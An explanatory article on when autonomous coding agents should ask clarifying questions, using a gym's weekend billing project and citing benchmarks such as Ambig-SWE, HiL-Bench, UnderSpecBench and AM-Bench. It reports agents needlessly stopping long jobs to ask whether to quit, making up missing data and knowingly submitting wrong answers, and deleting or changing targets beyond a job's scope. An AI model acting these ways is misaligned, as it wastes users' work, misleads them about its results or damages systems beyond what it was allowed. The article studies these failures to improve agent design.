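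One commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that the tool covers requests for access, missing information and preferences, which shouldn't share a timeout. The gym's project supports this. If the agent needs the payment provider's password, it can't substitute a default, however long it waits. It can safely choose the wording of the receipt after a minute without a reply. It should never overwrite the records because a timer has run out.

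### Questions as a safety check

A question protects the records only if the agent asks it, and the agent may overlook the danger or forget an instruction during compaction. Another participant in the discussion therefore argued that protection has to come from externally imposed limits on what the agent can do.

Permission prompts are one such limit, because the agent's software raises them whether or not the model is uncertain. But they also stop unattended work, so some users turn them off or approve whole groups of commands in advance. As nocode.tech points out, exempting permission prompts from the timer made little difference to those users. Their only remaining check was a question from the agent.

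The manager could instead give the agent read-only access to the old database for the weekend, so that it can copy the records but can't overwrite them, even if it concludes that it should. If the agent still needs other permissions, a setting that Anthropic added on 6 November can help. The setting automatically denies any action that would have waited for the user's permission, and the agent continues its turn. Commands that the manager has already approved still run.

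### Instructions for working alone

What an agent does when it has a question also depends on what its developer has told it about the user. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco reports finding a passage in Claude Code's program file stating that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task". According to the passage, the agent should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco was at the keyboard, though, and blamed the passage for work the agent had started without approval.

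This is one user's report. Milco found that Claude Code adds the passage only in some configurations, but did not establish which ones or compare the agent's behaviour with and without it. Milco's remedy was to tell the agent to ask the user about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. That may suit someone who is watching, but almost every line of a billing service involves such a decision, so the gym's agent would be stuck waiting for an answer by Saturday afternoon.

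Some users have had the opposite problem. *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit* describes complaints that Opus 4.7, a Claude model, interrupted long coding jobs for no apparent reason to ask whether it should stop. The article gives no names or counts, and its explanation, that Anthropic had trained the model to confirm its actions more often, is a guess. Still, such a pause would harm an unattended project more than a supervised one. If the agent asks at midnight on Friday whether to continue and then waits, the manager will return to find little work done.

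*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic aims for in training Claude. It says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, and that Claude should look for reasonable ways to avoid the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making its choices clear and reversible. Claude should keep working productively in the meantime, but be especially careful about destructive actions. Mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, and the moment before such an action is generally when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

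This closely matches the best plan for the member records. However, it is a statement of intent, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as intended.

The constitution and the passage that Milco found both let the agent proceed with reversible choices. The passage assumes that asking blocks the work, while the constitution encourages the agent to ask and continue. With AskUserQuestion alone, the agent has to choose between asking and working. To do both, it needs a way to ask without stopping, such as a file of open questions or permission to email the manager.

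Both texts would also let the agent build on a guess about refunds, because the agent can undo it later. The agent still has to limit how much work depends on the guess.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used 500,000 interactive sessions to compare how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it. Both happened more often on complex tasks, but Claude Code's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

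Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons, using samples of 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
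| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When an agent has to choose between approaches during a weekend run, it can often pick one and note the alternative instead of stopping. But it can't guess a missing password, so any work that needs that password has to wait. The gym's agent should test its access to the payment provider and both databases on Friday, before the manager leaves. That takes a few minutes and could remove one of the more common reasons for stopping.

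People interrupted most often to supply context or corrections. In at least some of these cases, the agent was presumably missing something and hadn't asked. Nobody will supply context or corrections to the gym's agent on Saturday.

Anthropic treats the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. The study doesn't measure whether the questions improved the work.

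The sessions also differ from an unattended weekend because turns were short and users were often there to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 45 minutes in early January. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Their willingness to let the agent run is therefore weak evidence that it would do as well with nobody watching.

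### Interrupting someone who is away

The manager may be out of the office but still reachable by phone. The agent could send a message on Saturday and keep working, which avoids the 47-hour wait but disturbs the manager's weekend. The earlier formula measures c(t), the penalty for asking a question later, in hours. Research on interruptions suggests that hours alone don't capture the effect on the person interrupted.

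Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had people answer emails in a simulated office job, sometimes with interruptions. People finished the interrupted work in less time, with no difference in quality. They seemed to compensate by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Whether an interruption was about the same subject as the work made no difference. An agent that counted only the manager's minutes would miss the added stress and effort.

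In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) modelled how people divide tasks such as editing a document into steps, and used the models to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. The timing affected how people felt and how considerate they found the interruption. A question between two steps tends to be easier to handle than one in the middle of a step, when the person has more to keep in mind.

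Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed systems that decide when to interrupt someone. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a system that compares the expected harm of interrupting a person with the expected harm of delaying the message. In a later approach called bounded deferral, the system holds a message for a busy person until they are free or a time limit runs out.

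A coding agent can use the decision deadline as the time limit for holding a question. If it discovers at 10 a.m. that it never asked about refunds, and the cancellation work starts at 2 p.m., it can hold the message for up to four hours, but noon is a better limit because it leaves the manager time to reply. The agent usually can't tell whether the manager is busy, but it can collect its questions into one message instead of sending three in an hour. The question about the old records can stay in the handover notes.

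These experiments involved people working at computers, and a manager at a family lunch may react differently. The agent can settle this on Friday by asking when it may send a message and what would be important enough for one.

### When silence counts as consent

The message may get no reply. Whether the agent may then treat its own recommendation as approved depends partly on what the silence reveals about the manager's view. Let p be the chance that the default is wrong, as before. Let a be the chance that the manager would reply in time if the default were wrong, and b the chance if it were right. After a silence, the chance that the default is wrong becomes

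p′ = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

If the manager is asleep, a and b are both zero and p′ equals p, so the agent has learned nothing. With p = 0.4 for the refund rule, "no refunds" is still 40% likely to be wrong after a night without a reply. A 60-second timer has much the same weakness, because someone who needs two minutes to think won't reply before it runs out, whatever they want.

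Silence is evidence that a default is right when the person is more likely to reply to a wrong default than to a right one. Suppose the manager reads every message, objects to 90% of wrong defaults in time, and confirms only half of the right ones. Then p′, the probability that an unanswered default is wrong, is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.30), or about 12%. That is low enough to keep building without refunds until Monday, but far too high to delete records that the chain may need.

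There is a good case for letting the agent continue without an answer. Someone who hands over a weekend's work has already left many decisions to the agent, and would usually prefer a service with one wrong rule to no service. One participant in the Hacker News discussion argued that models are now good enough to choose for themselves and let the user correct them afterwards. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 2,000 actions over a weekend would still take 16 irreversible ones, so the low percentage doesn't justify a general rule that silence means yes.

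The case against treating silence as an answer is strongest when the person doesn't know the rule. Claude Code's users in July had no reason to think that taking a minute to think would count as permission to continue. Mercer argues that a tool should never treat silence as consent to change the scope, grant a permission or do something destructive. Even for smaller matters, a timeout can make the record misleading. If the manager selects "refund unused days", hesitates and walks away, a tool that submits the selected option records an answer the manager hadn't settled on, and a later agent would have no reason to question it.

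The agent can avoid this by continuing without claiming consent. Its record should read "no reply by noon on Saturday; assuming no refunds", not "the manager approved no refunds". The agent should keep the question open and raise it again at the handover. Before continuing, it should save a version of the code it can return to. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion warned that Claude Code doesn't do this automatically when it pauses for an answer.

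Real consent is easier to get in advance. One participant in the discussion tells the agent things like "I'm going to make dinner" and how long to work alone, and says this usually works. The gym's manager could do the same on Friday: "I'm away until Monday at nine. Decide anything you can undo in an hour. Text me about anything bigger, and don't touch the old records." If the agent has a question about the receipt on Saturday, it can decide for itself without having to interpret the manager's silence.

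## How often agents guess wrongly or ask needlessly

An agent can make two kinds of mistake when it decides whether to ask. A missed question is one the agent should have asked but guessed at instead, as when it builds the gym's service without refunds and never asks about them. A needless question is one whose answer the agent already had, could have looked up or didn't need, such as the name of the payment provider. An agent that simply asks more questions will usually miss fewer, but will waste more of the manager's time.

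### Measuring the two errors

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, so needless questions lower it. Recall is the share of real gaps that the agent asks about, so missed questions lower it. Suppose the gym's request has four gaps that only the manager can fill: the refund rule, the old records, the nightly job's deadline, and what to do when a card payment fails. Three agents question the manager on Friday.

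| Agent | Questions | Gaps covered | Missed | Needless | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Talkative | 16 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Selective | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |

Precision alone makes the terse agent look perfect, and recall alone does the same for the talkative one. The last column combines them:

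F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score is high only if both parts are high, but it doesn't distinguish the terse agent from the talkative one. It also weights every gap equally, so the selective agent scores 0.67 whether it overlooked the finishing time or the old records.

Simpler measures, such as how often an agent asks questions, leave out even more. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for learning when to clarify a request, found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a request needed a question. The average number of rounds an agent needs to recover a missing requirement can also mislead. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 2,250 vague versions of 750 short programming problems and had eleven models and coding tools question a scripted user. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% of the missing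 requirements, taking an average of 1.90 rounds for each. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 rounds but recovered only 40%. The average excludes requirements the agent never recovered, so an agent that finds only the easy ones looks efficient.

### Missed questions

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents notice missing information. They had GPT-4o write shortened versions of 500 software problem reports that human reviewers had judged complete. The agent received either the full or the shortened report at random and could question a simulated user. In the agent's instructions, the researchers mentioned this option neutrally, encouraged it moderately, or described asking as critical to success.

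| Model | Encouragement to ask | Shortened reports with no question | Complete reports with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Moderate | 9% | 95% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen about nothing, yet both made the right choice about half the time. When the instructions changed, Claude Sonnet 3.5 traded needless questions for wrong guesses, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 reduced both errors, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Encouraging a model to ask can also backfire. DeepSeek-V2 missed 31% of the shortened reports with neutral instructions and 94% with the instructions that encouraged questions most strongly.

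These models are old, and the test was easier than most real requests. GPT-4o had removed more code and error messages than people usually leave out of a poor report, so the gaps should have been obvious. The gym's request looks complete, so its gaps would be harder to notice.

Agents also find many gaps only after they start exploring. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks with this in mind, half of them code changes and half database queries. Each contains three to five obstacles that only a person can clear: a missing value, an ambiguous phrase, or instructions that contradict each other. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick".

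On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. The gym's agent should therefore read the old script and look through the member records before it writes Friday's questions. It can do both without starting to build.

The table gives results for two of the models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

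| Task and model | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database query, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Code change, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Code change, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

On database queries, the two models' questions were equally precise, but GPT-5.4 asked about far fewer of the obstacles. Success falls faster than recall, the share of obstacles an agent asks about, because the agent must clear every obstacle to complete a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four obstacles would clear all four only 14% of the time.

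Some agents made up missing information. In one database task, the business notes stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist. GPT-5.4 assumed that the column represented "stable economic conditions" and used it in a query. Claude sometimes recognized the problem but continued. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 of its failures on database tasks in which it had pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

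Newer models do much better on these tasks. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The comparison with April is only approximate, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the original study, though that difference is far too small to explain the rise. Success rates don't show whether the newer models also ask more needless questions.

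All those scores come from a single harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from the same benchmark in products that programmers use. Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% with its normal set-up. When they gave it an extra question tool and told it that it must ask questions or it would fail, success rose to 53% and the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. For Claude Code with Opus 4.7, the best changes they found raised success only from 3% to 15%.

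The instructions that worked so well for Codex also forbade the agent from inferring answers from the existing code. This rule suits a benchmark designed so that the code never contains the answer. At the gym, it would make the agent ask the manager for the payment provider's name even though the name is already in the code.

### What the answers recover

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the Ambig-SWE agents to ask questions, all of them solved more of the issues with shortened reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, and Llama reached 54%. Claude's average run also grew from 65 steps to 75.

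Pu and colleagues measured the same effect on the 285 LHAW tasks. They also calculated the gain per question, which is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions the model asked across all its runs.

| Task and model | Runs with a question | Success without a user | Success with a user | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42.0% | 74.0% | 0.07 |
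| Tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 0.17 |
| Office work, GPT-5.2 | 87% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 0.04 |
| Office work, Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 31.7% | 36.5% | 0.24 |
| Code repair, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69.0% | 91.0% | 0.08 |
| Code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 0.00 |

In tool use, GPT-5.2 and Claude both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Like precision, gain per question favors agents that seldom ask. Gemini has the best figure in the table for that reason, yet its total gain on office work was smaller than GPT-5.2's. In code repair, asking many questions moved GPT-5.2 from well behind Claude to well ahead.

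Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the runs that included questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of its runs and too little in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. Across all the models, it judged that agents had asked too little in 26% of these runs, and in 48% of those where the agent failed the task. The most common fault was a badly formed question, usually one that combined several questions.

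Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when it was told the user was busy. When Pu and colleagues described the user as sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and the answers raised the share of checkpoints it passed by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The questions to the executive were more useful on average, so Claude seems to have dropped mainly weaker ones, but it dropped some good ones too. If the gym's manager mentions being in a hurry on Friday, the agent may treat that as a reason to guess about refunds.

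### Needless questions

Agents differ in how much they look up before asking. In the Ambig-SWE tests, Llama and DeepSeek asked the user which files to change in about 30% of the tasks, although an agent can find these by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 4 asked this in 12% of the tasks. It explored the code first, and learned almost as much as Qwen while asking an average of four questions per task instead of Qwen's six.

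The weaker models were more successful in the tasks where they got the file names. DeepSeek solved 13% of those tasks and 5% of the others. The two groups may have contained different kinds of task, so the file names may not explain the whole difference. Still, a weak agent can benefit from asking a question that a strong agent doesn't need to ask.

Another way to waste a person's time is to spread related questions over several messages. Li, Wu and Chang observed that GPT-5-Coder tended to ask about everything it needed at once, such as the sort order and the type of data. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data, wait for the answer, and then ask about the sort order. A manager who is about to leave may answer one message but not three. The gym's agent should therefore send a single message, with each decision on its own numbered line because combined questions were the most common fault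 in the LHAW runs.

The most recent figures on needless questions come from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

The 23% are harder to justify, but some of the 53% were probably welcome. When the user had asked to review an action first, the agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. Checking before an irreversible step can be useful even when the answer is predictable.

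The same agents failed to ask many questions they should have asked. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

Agents can still miss a requirement after asking about it. When an agent asked about a missing requirement on these information tasks, it met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. When the original request had stated the same requirements, the agents met 61% of them. Li and colleagues found a much lower failure rate in SWE-Clar, where GPT-6 Astra got 5.6% of 249 requirements partly or wholly wrong after the client had explained them in full.

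### Training agents to ask

Developers usually train coding agents to complete tasks, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a useful question. Trinh and colleagues tried rewarding questions directly when they trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks of one type. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each run, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the obstacles it had found.

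The trained model had better precision and recall on 30 new tasks and solved more of them. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code changes, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing missing information. However, 30 tasks are too few to measure the size of the improvement well.

The reward favours asking. Applied to the Friday questions of the gym's three agents, it would give the selective one 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45 points. The talkative agent would get 1.00 and the terse one 0.55, although those two have equal F1 scores. With four obstacles, finding one more is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. That may be right for someone sitting beside the agent, but the penalty should be larger for a manager who is hard to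 reach.

### Changing the wrong thing

A wrong guess can do the most harm when the agent is working on a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine operations jobs such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Each job is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

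Each job comes with 32 differently worded requests, which makes 2,208 in total. The wording varies in three ways:

- how clearly it states the action, in four levels
- how precisely it identifies the target, in four levels
- whether a mistake would stay contained or would affect a shared or live system.

The system and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

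After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. It records a violation if the agent changed anything other than the intended target or used a broader or more destructive operation than the job needed. Suppose the gym's manager asks an agent to delete "the old export", meaning one particular file in a folder of member lists. The agent would have the wrong target if it deleted last year's archive instead, and would exceed the scope of the job if it deleted the whole folder. A completion test would pass an agent that deleted the whole folder, because it checks only that the right file is gone.

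The table shows three of the five combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Correct, with no violation | Violation | Violation, among runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The study's abstract reports violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those where the agent stopped or asked, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 completed the most jobs correctly but also committed the most violations, because it acted in 83% of its runs and rarely asked.

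Clarity about the target mattered most. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs that acted were correct and free of violations, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several objects fit. A missing target also prompted more questions, presumably because the agent could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The gym's old records are irreplaceable, but the manager can't rely on the agent to be more cautious with them, which is another reason to give it read-only access.

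Vague wording doesn't explain every violation. Even when the request named the exact target, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond the scope of the job, though some of those requests were vague about the action. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their program accepts only one correct action per job and may count a few defensible alternatives as violations. Most of the models were small, and they ran with permission prompts switched off, as unattended agents often do.

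### Finished work that breaks a rule

A missing restriction is easy to overlook because the agent can finish without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the 20,160 runs. The study checked separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had respected the restrictions in the full request, such as which files it could open.

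| Request | Completed | Respected the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions vaguely worded | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the request left out the restrictions, agents completed as many tasks as with the full request, but none of the completed work was acceptable. Zero is a harsh score, because an agent can respect an unstated rule only by luck, by caution or by asking, and Huang and colleagues had also given the agents tools that could break the rules. The result is therefore better evidence of the harm caused by leaving out a restriction than of the agents' carelessness.

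The agents rarely asked about restrictions. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had then done as well as it did with the complete request. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when restrictions were missing.

An agent that hasn't been given a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told about a prohibition can keep working with nothing to prompt a question. So the gym's agent shouldn't wait until it is unsure about the old records. On Friday, it can ask as a matter of routine what it must not delete, read, send or spend.

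### The risks over a long project

Most of these tests last minutes, but the gym's project lasts a weekend. The table lists what each error can lead to over a weekend and how much of that anyone has measured.

| Error | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed question | Later work builds on a wrong assumption | Indirect: Cuadron and Gupta measured how bugs spread, but not misunderstood requests |
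| Missed question | The agent changes something without permission | Measured by Ji and colleagues in short, simulated jobs |
| Missed question | The work passes its tests, but nobody wanted it | Measured by Huang and colleagues for broken restrictions |
| Needless question | Work stalls until someone replies | Users' complaints and counts of stops, but not the hours lost |
| Needless question | The person stops reading and answers carelessly | Not measured for clarifying questions |
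| Needless question | The person ends up supervising work they meant to hand over | Only the number of questions |

The evidence on missed questions is much better than the evidence on needless ones. Researchers can detect a missed question by testing the finished work, but they would have to study people to learn how much harm a needless one does. Pu and colleagues name interruption, delay and loss of trust as harms, and leave all three for later work. This gap in the evidence may make frequent asking look better than it is.

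Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is the closest thing to evidence of careless answers. Users may be approving prompts without reading them, but the rate could also be high because agents mostly request reasonable things.

The two errors can also combine. If the gym's agent asks twelve trivial questions and the manager says yes to them all without much thought, the manager may answer the thirteenth, about overwriting the old records, the same way, leaving the agent without a reliable answer to a question it was right to ask. Putting the question about the records at the top of the message takes no extra work and makes this less likely.

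### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user replies at once, never gets tired and doesn't say "yes" just to end the conversation. Tests that use one therefore can't measure careless answers or the time an agent spends waiting for a reply, however realistic their tasks are. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

Which questions count as needless also depends on the simulation. In HiL-Bench, a language model compares each question with a list of obstacles and replies with either the exact answer or "irrelevant question". When Trinh and colleagues checked the model against human judgments, it recognized 91% of the valid questions, so an agent could lose credit for about one good question in eleven. The model also gives credit for at most one obstacle per question. If the gym's agent sent its Friday list as a single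 question, it would get credit for only one item, although a real manager would probably prefer the list.

Guessing works less well in these tests than it would at work, because Trinh and colleagues rejected any obstacle that an experienced programmer could resolve with a common default, such as retrying three times. That makes sense in a test of asking, but many defaults are right on an ordinary project. Every HiL-Bench task also contains at least three obstacles, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent avoids asking questions when a request is already complete. Ambig-SWE does test this, but nobody has published its results for the newest models.

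A business can collect some of the missing figures itself. At Monday's handover, the gym's manager could mark which of Friday's questions were worth answering, and the agent could list every default the manager rejected. The share of questions marked worth answering is the agent's precision with a real person. The number of rejected defaults is a minimum count of the questions the agent should have asked but didn't, since some wrong defaults will be discovered only later.
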